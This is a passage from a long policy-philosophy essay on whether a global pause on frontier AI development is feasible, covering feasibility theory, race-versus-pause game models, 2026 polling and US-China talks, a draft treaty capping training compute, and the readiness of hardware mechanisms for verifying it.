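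Wiens has three objections to Lawford-Smith's account, and Silva responds at most length to the objection that supposedly soft resources have hard limits. People can obtain only so much money, institutional capacity and political will, so Wiens thinks economics and politics can rule outcomes out, as logic and physics do, and not merely rank them. Silva replies that such absolute limits are hard constraints, and that soft constraints exist alongside them. He argues that the United States has the resources for a fairer and cheaper health system, but that political culture and vested interests stand in the way, and that persuasion and bargaining could overcome these obstacles.

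Silva also thinks that Wiens looks too much at the world's total resources and too little at each agent's. A volunteer group has to raise money and change thousands of minds to improve a health bill's chances, whereas a senator only has to vote for it. He also questions the need to have all the ingredients at once. To find out whether he can bake a chocolate cake on Sunday, he says, it would be bizarre to work out whether he could also make every other dish he likes. He would judge each goal separately and only then ask which goals fit together.

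Silva is right about the cake, but his reply concerns competing goals. A single goal with several requirements needs all of them met at the same time, which his account does not deny. A global halt is one such goal. Showing that inspection is affordable, that a treaty could pass the Senate and that China might sign would not show that all three could happen together.

Wiens's objection from ordinary language is weaker. Goodluck Jonathan, then president of Nigeria, said it wasn't feasible to start an African free trade regime in 2017 because conditions on the continent would not allow it to run smoothly. Prodipto Ghosh, a former Indian civil servant, said it wasn't feasible for India to go beyond voluntary cuts in greenhouse gases because that would severely constrain growth. Neither man meant that the policy would violate logic or the laws of nature. Silva doesn't address this objection directly,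 but Southwood gives a reason to give it little weight. Competent speakers use "feasible" both with and without counting the agent's own will, so usage can't settle which is correct. Ghosh's remark also sounds more like a complaint about economic cost.

Wiens's objection about assurance matters most for AI. People with good motives may hold back from a joint effort because the stakes are high and they can't be sure that others will do their part. Wiens thinks the breakdown of economic cooperation between the world wars was probably an example. He says that an account that always supposes the agent tries leaves out this blameless reluctance. The American and Chinese governments could be in this position. Each might prefer a halt that both sides observe over an unrestricted race, but still refuse for fear that the other would cheat.

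Stemplowska discusses a medical version from Estlund. A patient will die unless one doctor, Slice, operates and another, Patch, stitches the wound, and surgery without stitches would make the death agonising. Each doctor has good reason to believe that the other is going golfing, and they can't contact each other. She concludes that saving the patient isn't feasible for them. The US and Chinese governments are better placed because they can talk, though a promise is less credible when the side making it could gain by breaking it.

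Silva doesn't address assurance directly either, but on his theory of ability each government can sign, because it would succeed if it tried. Lawford-Smith does count some of the fear of being cheated as a constraint. When we assess what Washington can do, Beijing's fear is a soft constraint because it is other people's motivation, but Washington's own fear doesn't count. Excluding Washington's own fear seems right if we want to know whether Washington has an excuse for not signing, since a frightened government can demand inspections before it commits itself.

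Hamlin considers the difference between the two accounts relatively minor, and in practice he is mostly right. An investigator using either one would look at the same money, institutions, technology and attitudes. The accounts differ mainly over how to treat an agent's own motivation, and even then Wiens excuses only people who cannot motivate themselves to act.

### Should a threshold turn degrees into yes or no?

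Something with a 3% chance of success passes Lawford-Smith's binary test, but many people would call it infeasible. Brennan and Southwood define feasibility as "reasonable probability of success conditional upon trying", which requires a probability well above zero, because they want to exclude flukes such as an untrained person succeeding at brain surgery. Stemplowska uses a minimum of 50%, though she is open to a higher or lower figure.

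Silva and the multivocal account both require intention and skill, which is enough to exclude flukes without a threshold. A threshold does make a difference when an agent has all the relevant skill but still faces terrible odds.

Southwood holds that feasibility judgments settle which options are worth deliberating about. That view gives another reason to want a yes-or-no answer, because an option is either worth deliberating about or not. But Guillery, in a doctoral thesis on feasibility, argues against the binary definitions that other philosophers have proposed.

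The best-known difficulty for a threshold is a dilemma. Its defenders have to say either that people should sometimes do what is infeasible for them, or that what is feasible depends on the alternatives. Chahboun's *The reasonability threshold in feasibility as 'conditional probability'* illustrates this with a jump from a fifth-floor window that the jumper has a one in ten chance of surviving. Jumping is reasonable if the building is on fire and there is no other way out, but the odds are far too low if the jumper only wants to save time and catch the last bus. Chahboun thinks that defenders can escape the dilemma, and that feasibility needs a threshold to serve its purpose in political theory.

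The dilemma arises for AI. Two people could agree that a global halt has a 5% chance of success if the American president does his best. One of them expects superintelligence to kill everyone, as Bensinger and colleagues do, and calls a halt feasible because the danger makes even a 5% chance worth pursuing. The other thinks the danger is small and calls a halt infeasible. They would appear to disagree about politics when they disagree about the danger. However philosophers end up defining "feasible", it is clearer to state the probability, the agent and the deadline, and to argue separately about whether the probability is high enough to act on.

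### A worked example

The following numbers are invented for illustration. The outcome is a one-year global halt that begins before the end of 2028, and the two agents are the US president and a group that campaigns for a pause.

The president's best action is to offer China a treaty. For the treaty to work, China has to agree, Congress has to provide the legal powers, and the signatories have to enforce the halt everywhere for a year. If the chances of these steps are 20%, 50% and 60%, each assuming that the earlier steps have succeeded, the treaty's chance of working is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.06, or 6%. The president could instead halt American development first and hope that other countries follow, but suppose this has only a 2% chance of working. Scalar feasibility is the best action's chance of success, so it is 6%.

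The campaign group can't offer a treaty itself, so its best action is to lobby the president. Suppose lobbying has a 2% chance of persuading him to make the offer, and he would never make it otherwise. The group's figure is then 0.02 × 0.06 = 0.0012, or 0.12%.

Now relax one soft constraint. China's leaders become more willing to negotiate, and the chance that they would agree rises from 20% to 50%.

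| Illustrative figures | US president | Campaign group |
|---|---|---|
| President makes the offer | Assumed | 2% |
| China agrees (before, after) | 20%, 50% | 20%, 50% |
| Congress provides the powers | 50% | 50% |
| Signatories enforce the halt for a year | 60% | 60% |
| **Scalar feasibility before** | **6%** | **0.12%** |
| **Scalar feasibility after** | **15%** | **0.3%** |

The change in China multiplies both results by two and a half. In practice the increase would probably be larger, since a more willing China would probably also enforce the halt better.

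The president's reluctance appears only in the campaign group's column. If he became more open to the idea, so that lobbying had a 50% chance of persuading him, the group's original figure would rise from 0.12% to 3%, while his own would stay at 6%.

The halt is feasible on the binary test for both the president and the campaign group, before and after China softens. With a 50% threshold, it is never feasible for either. With a 10% threshold, it becomes feasible for the president when China softens but remains infeasible for the campaign group.

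### Sorting the objections

Critics often present soft constraints as if they were hard ones. One example is the claim that joining a pause would be irrational. The game-theory argument behind it is valid, but its conclusion depends on how much each side gains by racing. Inspections, penalties or new evidence about the danger could change those gains, so the constraint is soft.

A halt requires people to stop developing AI further, and people often refrain from doing things they know how to do. The objection that "it is too late" does rest on a hard constraint, because nobody can undo an invention, but a halt doesn't require anyone to forget how AI works.

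A similar objection to the aligned sovereign is that people's values conflict, so no ruler could satisfy them all. Hamlin treats genuine conflicts between values as a matter of feasibility, since they make some combinations of values impossible to realise. If he is right, no superintelligence, however capable, could satisfy every value in full. But one might still be able to govern in a way that is good for people on the whole, which is all the proposal requires.

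The objection "nobody could check" is harder to classify. If a halt can't work without detection, and no existing method would detect a forbidden training run, the constraint is hard for now. If inspectors would catch half of the violations, the constraint is soft, because missed violations make success less likely but not impossible.

| Objection | Kind of constraint | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
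| **To a global pause** | | |
| It is too late, because the knowledge exists | Hard, but it rules out only un-inventing AI | Nothing, though a halt doesn't need it to change |
| Nobody could check | Time-sensitive hard if no method works, soft if some methods partly work | Better inspection methods |
| Washington and Beijing will not agree | Soft for everyone else; each government's own refusal is a choice | Persuasion, pressure, new leaders |
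| Joining would be irrational | Soft | Inspections, penalties, evidence of danger |
| AI companies cannot afford to stop | Soft for outsiders; for the companies, a cost | Law, compensation, a halt that binds competitors |
| **To an aligned sovereign** | | |
| No ruler could satisfy all values | Hard, but it rules out only a perfect sovereign | Nothing |
| Nobody knows how to give a superintelligence good goals | Time-sensitive hard, unless someone proves it impossible | Advances in alignment |
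| The public would never accept it | Soft | Changes in attitudes |
| Governments would not give up power | Soft for everyone else; for governments, a choice | Incentives, pressure, fear of something worse |

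## Whether a global pause can be reached

A global pause is logically and physically possible, so the next question is whether anyone could reach one from the world of December 2026. In *Why Not Socialism?* (2009), the philosopher G. A. Cohen separated the question of whether people could get to socialism from the question of whether it would last if they did. Philosophers call these accessibility and stability. Driving on the right is stable once everybody does it, but no single driver can move a whole country over from the left. Sweden switched overnight in September 1967 because its government could set a date and make every driver follow it. No government has that power over the countries that would have to stop developing AI, so they would need another route to a pause.

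### The steps on the way

Erman, in *What is Political About Political Feasibility?*, objects to treating politics as one more constraint in a list beside economics and psychology. On her account, an outcome is politically feasible if a path runs to it from present conditions through politics. The path has four elements, each of which affects the others: what the agents are capable of, enactment, the distribution of power, and compliance. For a global pause, the most obvious path has five steps:

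1. Washington and Beijing each come to want a pause, or at least to prefer one to a race.
2. They negotiate terms that both can accept.
3. Each makes the agreement binding at home.
4. They bring in the other countries that matter, such as those that make advanced chips or host large data centres.
5. Every government makes its own companies stop.

Wanting and negotiating depend on the agents' capacities. Enactment covers ratification and domestic law. The distribution of power determines who can block the agreement and who can push reluctant countries into it, and compliance begins with the companies. (Whether governments would keep their word for years afterwards is a question about stability.)

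Many sceptics think the route is closed at the very beginning, because no government could have a good reason to want a pause.

### The argument that racing is always better

A strategy is *dominated* if some other strategy does better whatever the other players do. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two suspects gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whether or not the other confesses. So both confess, and both get longer sentences than if neither had.

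*Why I Think Pause is Impossible*, an online essay, argues that pausing AI is dominated in this way, however dangerous a government thinks superintelligence is. It names four conditions that a pause would need and argues that none of them holds:

- The game would have to go on indefinitely. Rivals can cooperate if each expects to meet the other again, since cheating today brings punishment tomorrow. Game theorists call this result the folk theorem, and the essay uses it to explain why the Cold War never became a nuclear war. But the first country to build superintelligence might end the game, because its rivals could no longer catch up or punish it.
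- Each side would have to be able to check on the other. The essay repeats the familiar objection that nobody could.
- Pausing would have to be rational for a government that can't tell how likely its rival is to cheat. The essay applies a rule called minimax regret: work out the most you could come to regret each option, then choose the option for which that is smallest. A government that pauses could end up permanently subordinate to a cheat. A government that cheats risks sanctions or a military strike, which are bad but limited. So it should cheat.
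- Uncertainty would have to favour caution. A hiker who is unsure whether a slope will avalanche does well to wait. But a government can safely wait only if its rival's chance of cheating is very close to zero, and the essay argues that no government could establish this in time.

The regret argument doesn't show that racing dominates pausing, because minimax regret compares only the worst cases, and a dominated option has to be worse in every case. Pausing can even be the choice that minimizes maximum regret once extinction is among the possible outcomes, because a government that raced and lost control of its own system might have far more to regret than one that paused and lost to a rival.

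The argument about repetition is stronger. Cooperation requires only a high enough chance of another round, not an endless game. The essay accepts this for games that might end by accident, but argues that here a player would end the game on purpose because they would benefit from winning.

One reader objected that if nobody can control superintelligence, AI systems may be the only winners, and a country that cheats will lose along with everyone else. The essay's author conceded that the argument assumes victory is worth having, and that a victory that might end in catastrophe is a gamble rather than a clear reward, but still thought a pause would fail, partly because the countries most likely to cheat would be the most reckless.

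### A model in which stopping can pay

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026) builds that lottery into the payoffs of a game between two states, a Frontrunner and a Laggard, which each choose once between racing and pausing. (Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.) A state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of its superintelligence. A state that pauses moves more slowly but faces no such risk if it wins.

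A safe win is worth 1. A safe defeat is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so the loser gets nothing if W is 1. If either state loses control, both pay a cost C. Write s for a state's own level of safety and r for its rival's, with 1 for pausing and 0.85 for racing. The state's expected payoff is then:

P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C]

The chance of winning depends on how far ahead the Frontrunner is and on σ, which measures technological uncertainty. When σ is low, a small lead almost guarantees victory. In one of the paper's settings, σ is 0.2 and W is 1. If neither state has a lead in this setting, each wins half the time when both make the same choice, but a state that races beats one that pauses about 68% of the time.

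Now suppose that C is also 1. This means that going from defeat to catastrophe is exactly as bad as going from victory to defeat. State A, racing against a pauser, gets 0.68 × (0.85 − 0.15), or about 0.48. If both pause, A gets 0.5 × 1 = 0.50. The formula gives these payoffs, with A's first:

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.22, 0.48 |
| **A races** | 0.48, 0.22 | 0.28, 0.28 |

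A does slightly better by pausing if B pauses, and better by racing if B races, so neither strategy dominates. Mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable, but both states prefer the mutual pause. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Roussel and colleagues call it the world of "Trust".

More generally, stopping beats racing against a rival that has stopped when:

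C > W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−(1 − s)/σ)) × P(lose) − 1

Here s is the safety level of a racer, 0.85, and P(lose) is the state's chance of losing if both pause. With the figures above, the right-hand side is 0.76. If C is lower than that, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and the sceptics are right. If C is above about 2.16, stopping is better even against a rival that races, so a government that was frightened enough would stop alone. Stopping is easier when the prize is less decisive. If W is 0.7 instead of 1, the two thresholds fall to 0.23 and 1.22.

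Suppose one side has a lead, so that the Frontrunner would win 73% of the time if both paused, and C is still 1. The Frontrunner then does better by pausing whatever the Laggard does, but the Laggard does better by racing, because the Frontrunner's pause gives it a chance to catch up. Roussel and colleagues call this "Subversion". If the United States is well ahead of China, the same level of fear might lead Washington to pause but not Beijing.

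The model assumes that a pause removes all the risk and that somebody then builds superintelligence safely, which favors pausing. It therefore describes a temporary pause, not an open-ended one. If a pause left some risk in place, C would have to be higher for the pause to be worthwhile. The model has only two players, and Roussel and colleagues expect that with more players, a pause would make sense in fewer cases. They also accept that a pause could fail for practical reasons even if it is in the players' interest.

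### The disputed premise

Both sides accept that controlling a superintelligence would bring enormous power. They disagree about whether winning the race is worth the risk of losing control. A pause can make sense even if winning the race has value. In the matrix, a victory won by racing is worth 0.70 on average, but a 68% chance of that is worth less than a 50% chance of a safe victory worth 1.

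The essay's requirement that a state be nearly certain its rival will pause also depends on C. With C at 1, the payoffs imply that a state should pause if it is at least 70% sure that its rival will. With C at 2, it needs to be only about 6% sure. Greater fear of AI can therefore make up for some weakness in inspections, which the dominance argument doesn't account for.

A government that equates losing control with human extinction would presumably put C well above 2, while one that expects a damaging but recoverable accident might put it close to zero. The route to a pause depends on the value governments believe, which Roussel and colleagues argue is rising. They cite warnings from leading scientists, opinion polls, and the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023. This is fairly weak evidence. Britain and the United States later set up institutes to study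 AI safety, but that is a much smaller step than giving up the race.

### What restraint would take

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was speaking only for himself, arrives at a stag hunt with simpler numbers in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (March 2026). In his example, a country faces a 50% chance of extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival is rushing, the country does better to rush too, since getting there first is both safer and more advantageous. But if the rival is holding back, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, and a stronger position among the survivors may well not be worth that. Carlsmith adds that some governments may not face a stag hunt at all. A government that thinks the danger is imaginary will race whatever the others do, and wouldn't want even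 a mutual pause.

This is why he considers political will the first and most central bottleneck. He thinks it could change a lot as AI affects more people's lives. He borrows the example of the Second World War, in which the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people, to show what frightened countries can do.

Carlsmith thinks that if the political will existed, binding AI companies to a pause would be one of the easier steps. Governments already make aircraft manufacturers and drug companies meet safety standards, and they outlaw some kinds of research. Getting rival countries to stop is harder. Like PauseAI, Carlsmith thinks the supply of chips gives governments some leverage. But they would also need a response to any country that refused to join or threw out the inspectors, and the available threats include cyberattacks and air strikes, which could start a war.

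The terms for *ending* a pause could also make it harder to start one. Carlsmith wants safety research to continue during a pause and development to resume once it is safe enough. An international body would then have to examine evidence about the most advanced systems, and the US government would worry that some examiners were passing its secrets to China. A halt with no plan for ending it would avoid this problem, but Carlsmith thinks governments are less likely to adopt one. He guesses that a large coalition could prevent anyone from building the most dangerous systems for at least a few years, but he is much more doubtful about decades.

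### American opinion in autumn 2026

Recent polls give a fairly good picture of political will among the American public. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a poll of 2,140 American adults, interviewed between 24 and 28 September, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. In the poll, 64% said AI development in the United States was too fast, and 8% said it was too slow. The share saying it was too fast was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans.

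President Trump opposes slowing down because he fears that China would gain an advantage. The public seems less concerned about that. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults polled thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China.

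But people who think AI is moving too fast don't necessarily want it to stop. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, gave Americans four options for what US AI companies should do. 30% wanted the companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

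Support for a stop was higher in a 2025 poll that Roussel and colleagues cite, in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Some of the gap probably comes from the wording. "Powerful AI systems" could include products that people already use, while superintelligence doesn't exist yet. A pause that spared existing products might therefore be more popular than the Quinnipiac figure suggests. Both September questions were about AI in the United States, so we can't tell from the answers how many people would support a treaty that also bound China.

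Public opinion influences treaty ratification mainly through the president and the Senate. A two-thirds Senate vote would almost certainly need senators from both parties, so the views of Republicans are especially important. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found in a September survey that 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

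### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in late September and set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which is about AI in general despite the name. The White House described it as a forum for exchanging views on risks and benefits (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). The two governments also agreed on a direct channel for reporting AI incidents. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) noted that it wasn't clear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would have to tell the other.

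Neither measure limits what anyone may build. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports this remark and a speech by the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, on 10 November. Bessent expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Six days later, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

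The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese state news agency's account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, ed., 2026), reports that Xi asked for closer coordination against AI's security risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. Trump called for more cooperation on "super intelligence", farm products and energy. But he also said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation that could control AI, according to *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026).

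The most definite result concerned weapons. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This restricts how armies use AI but doesn't limit how capable AI can become. It shows that the two governments can agree on a rule about AI when they have to give up little, but it is only weak evidence that they could agree on one that required them to give up a lot.

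Neither government asked for a pause in any of these statements. Xi's wish for human control is as compatible with building more capable systems and supervising them as it is with a pause. Trump has rejected limits much weaker than a pause. So the two countries have not taken the first step on the path, which is to want a pause. They have made a little progress towards being able to negotiate one, since their officials could use the dialogue to discuss it if the leaders change their minds. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

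The chip restrictions could help or hinder a pause. They slow China's progress and demonstrate the leverage Carlsmith has in mind. But if they widen the American lead, they bring the situation closer to Subversion, in which the country behind has more reason to race. They may also encourage China to make its own chips, which would weaken that leverage later. Bessent said Chinese companies were ordering few of the American chips they can still buy because China is trying to build its own supply, although he thought China was probably many years behind. The restrictions may also make negotiations harder. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the restrictions to test the improvement in relations.

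### Multiplying the steps

It is tempting to estimate the chance of a pause by giving each of the five steps a probability and multiplying. If every step looks like a coin toss, the result is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 3%. (All the numbers from here on are illustrative.)

This calculation is correct only if the steps are independent, and they almost certainly aren't. Suppose there is a 50% chance that governments become seriously alarmed about AI. If they do, each step has an 80% chance of success, and if they don't, each has a 20% chance. Each step on its own still has a 50% chance of success, but the chance that all five succeed is 0.5 × 0.8⁵ + 0.5 × 0.2⁵, or about 16%.

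| Step | Chance considered alone | Chance if all earlier steps succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Both governments want a pause | 50% | 50% |
| They agree on terms | 50% | 68% |
| Both make it binding at home | 50% | 76% |
| Other countries join | 50% | 79% |
| Companies stop | 50% | 80% |
| **Product of the column** | **3%** | **16%** |

The figures in the right-hand column are the ones to multiply. They rise because each completed step is evidence that governments are alarmed, which makes the remaining steps more likely. For ratification, the relevant Senate is the one that would exist after an American president and a Chinese leader had both decided that AI was dangerous enough to stop and had agreed on how to do it. Someone who says that the Senate would never ratify a pause is probably picturing today's Senate.

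One step can also make another less likely. In Subversion, a large lead makes Washington more willing to pause and Beijing less willing. If two governments each had a 50% chance of wanting a pause, the chance of both wanting one at the same time might be only 10%, rather than the 25% you would get by multiplying.

The estimate also depends on how many steps are counted. A critic can make almost any project look hopeless by dividing it into twenty stages and giving each a 70% chance, which makes the overall chance less than 1%. A supporter can make success look too likely by leaving out a stage that might fail.

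There may be more than one route to a pause. Suppose a treaty has a 16% chance of producing one, a coalition that used its control of chip supplies to force others to stop has a 6% chance, and an American halt that other countries chose to copy has a 3% chance. The chance that at least one of these would work is between 16%, the highest of the three, and 25%, their sum. It is probably towards the lower end, because alarm about AI would help all three, so they would tend to succeed or fail together.

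Lawford-Smith's scalar test scores an agent's best available action, and that action can be a plan with a fallback. A president could offer China a treaty and turn to the coalition only if the talks failed. Scoring the treaty alone would understate how feasible a pause is for him. The order matters, though, because threatening China's chip supply first might ruin the chances of a treaty.

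## Whether a global pause would hold

Suppose the American and Chinese governments sign a treaty and shut down their largest training runs in 2028, but two years later one of them quietly starts again. They would have reached a global pause but failed to keep it, so in Cohen's terms the pause would have been accessible but not stable. Stability matters here because many supporters of a pause want it to last for decades.

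### Does stability belong to feasibility?

Philosophers disagree about whether an outcome that wouldn't last can count as feasible. Wiens (2012), in *Analyzing Feasibility Constraints*, lists Cohen, John Rawls, Geoffrey Brennan and Philip Pettit, and Gilabert and Lawford-Smith among those who require stability, though he notes that Lawford-Smith's later work does not commit her to the requirement. Wiens leaves it out because his test covers only resources. A juggler who keeps seven balls in the air for ten seconds has done something feasible, even though the balls soon come down. In a footnote, Wiens warns against combining several considerations into one feasibility score, since people may want to trade them off against each other, and names stability as one they might want to weigh separately.

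For a pause, it is easy to sidestep the dispute by putting the duration into the outcome. A one-year halt and a thirty-year halt are different outcomes, and the second is less feasible on anybody's account. If a halt had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 60% chance of lasting ten years (0.95¹⁰) but only a 21% chance of lasting thirty. Cutting the yearly risk to 2% would raise those figures to 82% and 55%. (These rates are invented, and a real one would change from year to year.)

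A government that secretly resumes AI development during a pause might gain an advantage, unlike a driver who switches to the left while everybody else keeps right. A pause therefore needs some way of catching cheats and making them stop.

### The draft agreement

In November 2025, four members of MIRI's governance team, including Barnett and Scher, published a proposed treaty meant to do this. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) has fifteen articles, with a commentary on each. The United States and China would lead a coalition open to all countries and would be the first two members of an Executive Council that decides by consensus. A technical body under the council would coordinate inspections and keep the rules up to date.

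The central rules limit the computing used to train an AI system, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve, and developers may use only techniques on an approved list |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited, apart from exceptions for uses that the technical body considers safe |

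Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a system can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it, so they limit the computing used for training instead. The cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is a little below what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for a model that was near the state of the art in August 2025. They call all their numbers guesses. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the cap and released many of them openly. Nobody can recall the released ones, so the draft limits only their further training, to 10²³ FLOP.

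Inspectors can't enforce a cap unless they know where the chips are. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s (an AI chip made by Nvidia) would have to keep the chips in a registered and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. Those 16 chips would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Governments would have 120 days to find and register all clusters above the threshold, and would then update the register at least every 90 days. Owners could keep their chips and use them for permitted work, such as running existing chatbots. Inspectors would also track each new chip from the factory to the data centre, and members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to countries outside the agreement.

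The draft also restricts research, because a cap on computing would fail if researchers kept finding ways to do more with less computing. It would restrict work on better training methods for general-purpose AI, methods for training across many scattered sites, and better AI chips. Work on specific applications such as drug discovery or self-driving cars could continue. To check compliance, officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical, which makes monitoring more feasible than it sounds. They say they are "not excited about the prospect of restricting research", but see no alternative.

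A member that suspects cheating could ask for a challenge inspection, and the host country would have 24 hours to open the site. Sanctions could follow. As a last resort, members could take "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. Other members would promise not to retaliate. A country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and give up or disable its large chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment, and it could still face Protective Actions after leaving.

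Under these rules, challenge inspections need the consensus of the Executive Council, where both the United States and China sit, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Each would still have its satellites and spies, and the technical body would have to pass on everything it learned. But enforcement between these two countries, which matter most, would ultimately depend on national intelligence and the fear of retaliation. A nuclear power's promise not to retaliate against an air strike is also hard to believe.

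Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to adopt all this at once. They sketch a hypothetical path in six stages:

1. The United States and China make joint declarations and begin tracking chips.
2. They set up secure channels between officials, exchange confidential disclosures and warn each other before large training runs.
3. They negotiate limits and test ways of checking them.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
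5. Researchers and governments use the time to work on alignment and on problems such as unemployment and the concentration of power.
6. The world builds superintelligence safely.

The channel for reporting AI incidents that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 resembles a small piece of the second stage.

They acknowledge that the world would forgo useful AI, industry and financial markets would lose money, the United States would give up its lead, and inspections might leak secrets. A government could also abuse the power to monitor computing and track researchers. They consider this less dangerous than the present course, which they think could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of a superintelligence, if anyone could control it.

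### What inspectors would have to detect

Undeclared chips are the easiest violation to find when many are kept in one place. A data centre with hundreds of thousands of AI chips draws about as much power as a small city, and satellites can detect its transmission lines and waste heat. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate sites with around 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be difficult to find. They also estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

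A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s would pass the 10²⁴ FLOP cap in about 12 days, but Scher and colleagues deliberately set the cap below the level they consider dangerous. A run a hundred times larger would take the same cluster more than three years, which gives an informer or an intelligence service more time to expose it.

Inspectors would also have to make sure that nobody used declared chips for forbidden training. This is where the technology is least ready. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, sorted 20 hardware mechanisms into four levels of readiness as of April 2026. The main ones for a pause are these:

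| Mechanism | Readiness | Time needed to field it |
|---|---|---|
| Power monitoring, to find large sites | Deployable | Available now |
| Physical inspection | Deployable | Available now |
| Export controls on chips and chipmaking machines | Deployable | Already in force |
| Software that recognises AI training from power and network use | Deployable if operators cooperate, near-term if they try to deceive it | Now, or after further engineering |
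| Registry of individual chips | Near-term | Engineering, but no basic research |
| Checking a chip's location by timing its signals | Near-term in software | Engineering, but no basic research |
| Counting operations on the chip itself | Needs research | 18 months to 4 years, then about 4 more for wide use |
| Cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model | Needs research | The same |
| Off-switches built into chips | Needs research | The same |
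| Secure chip areas that certify what a chip has run | Needs research at this scale | Several years |
| Training runs that start only when several governments approve by digital signature | Speculative | Nobody has built a prototype |

Ansari concludes that the mechanisms a treaty needs most are the least mature. If chip companies began work on the research-stage mechanisms today, these might be in wide use between 2032 and 2034. Even among the available mechanisms, power monitoring can't distinguish AI training from climate simulation without other evidence. The recognition software identified AI training with 95% accuracy in tests, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators trying to fool it.

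Under the MIRI draft, a pause could begin with today's hardware. Inspectors would work inside data centres, and owners would have to switch off chips when the inspectors couldn't be sure what they were doing. This would leave more chips idle than a pause with better hardware would, and the owners of idle data centres would want the rules changed. Scher and colleagues hope the better hardware will come sooner than Ansari expects. They allow two to five years to develop secure mechanisms and another one or two to fit them to chips that inspectors are already tracking.

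Ansari thinks the hardware doesn't have to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves traces that inspectors can find later. A state with a good laboratory could probably defeat the protections on a few chips, but he thinks it implausible that anyone could do this by hand to thousands. He worries more about a state compromising chips during design or manufacture, since that could affect an entire production run.

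Forbidden research is harder to detect than forbidden training runs. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence services to notice a large project but admit a few people looking for an entirely different approach to AI might need only ordinary computers.

Existing AI systems have become a bigger problem for a pause since Scher and colleagues drafted theirs. Their draft focuses on training and lets people go on using existing systems, because in August 2025 they judged that those systems did not obviously seem able to do much to bring superintelligence closer. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, draws on an assessment of Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. He believes that AI is already speeding up AI research at the company and will probably accelerate it dramatically in 2027. If so, permitted models running in an ordinary data centre could be doing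 prohibited research. Scher and colleagues warned that checking how existing systems are used is much harder than detecting the training of new ones, and that it might become impossible if AI advanced far enough before a halt. A pause that began in 2027 would therefore need more intrusive monitoring than the one they drafted.

### How a fixed cap loosens

Even if nobody broke the cap, it would restrain AI less each year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate from 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, as researchers find better algorithms. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a run at the cap after t years can achieve as much as a run of this size could when the pause began:

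10²⁴ × gᵗ FLOP

These figures are illustrative. The first row continues the 2024 estimate as if the limits on research had no effect. In the other two, the limits slow progress but don't stop it.

| Efficiency gain per year | Effective size of the cap after 5 years | After 10 years | Years until a run of 10²² FLOP matches the original cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 243 times the original | 59,000 times | 4.2 |
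| 1.5 times | 7.6 times | 58 times | 11.4 |
| 1.1 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times | 48 |

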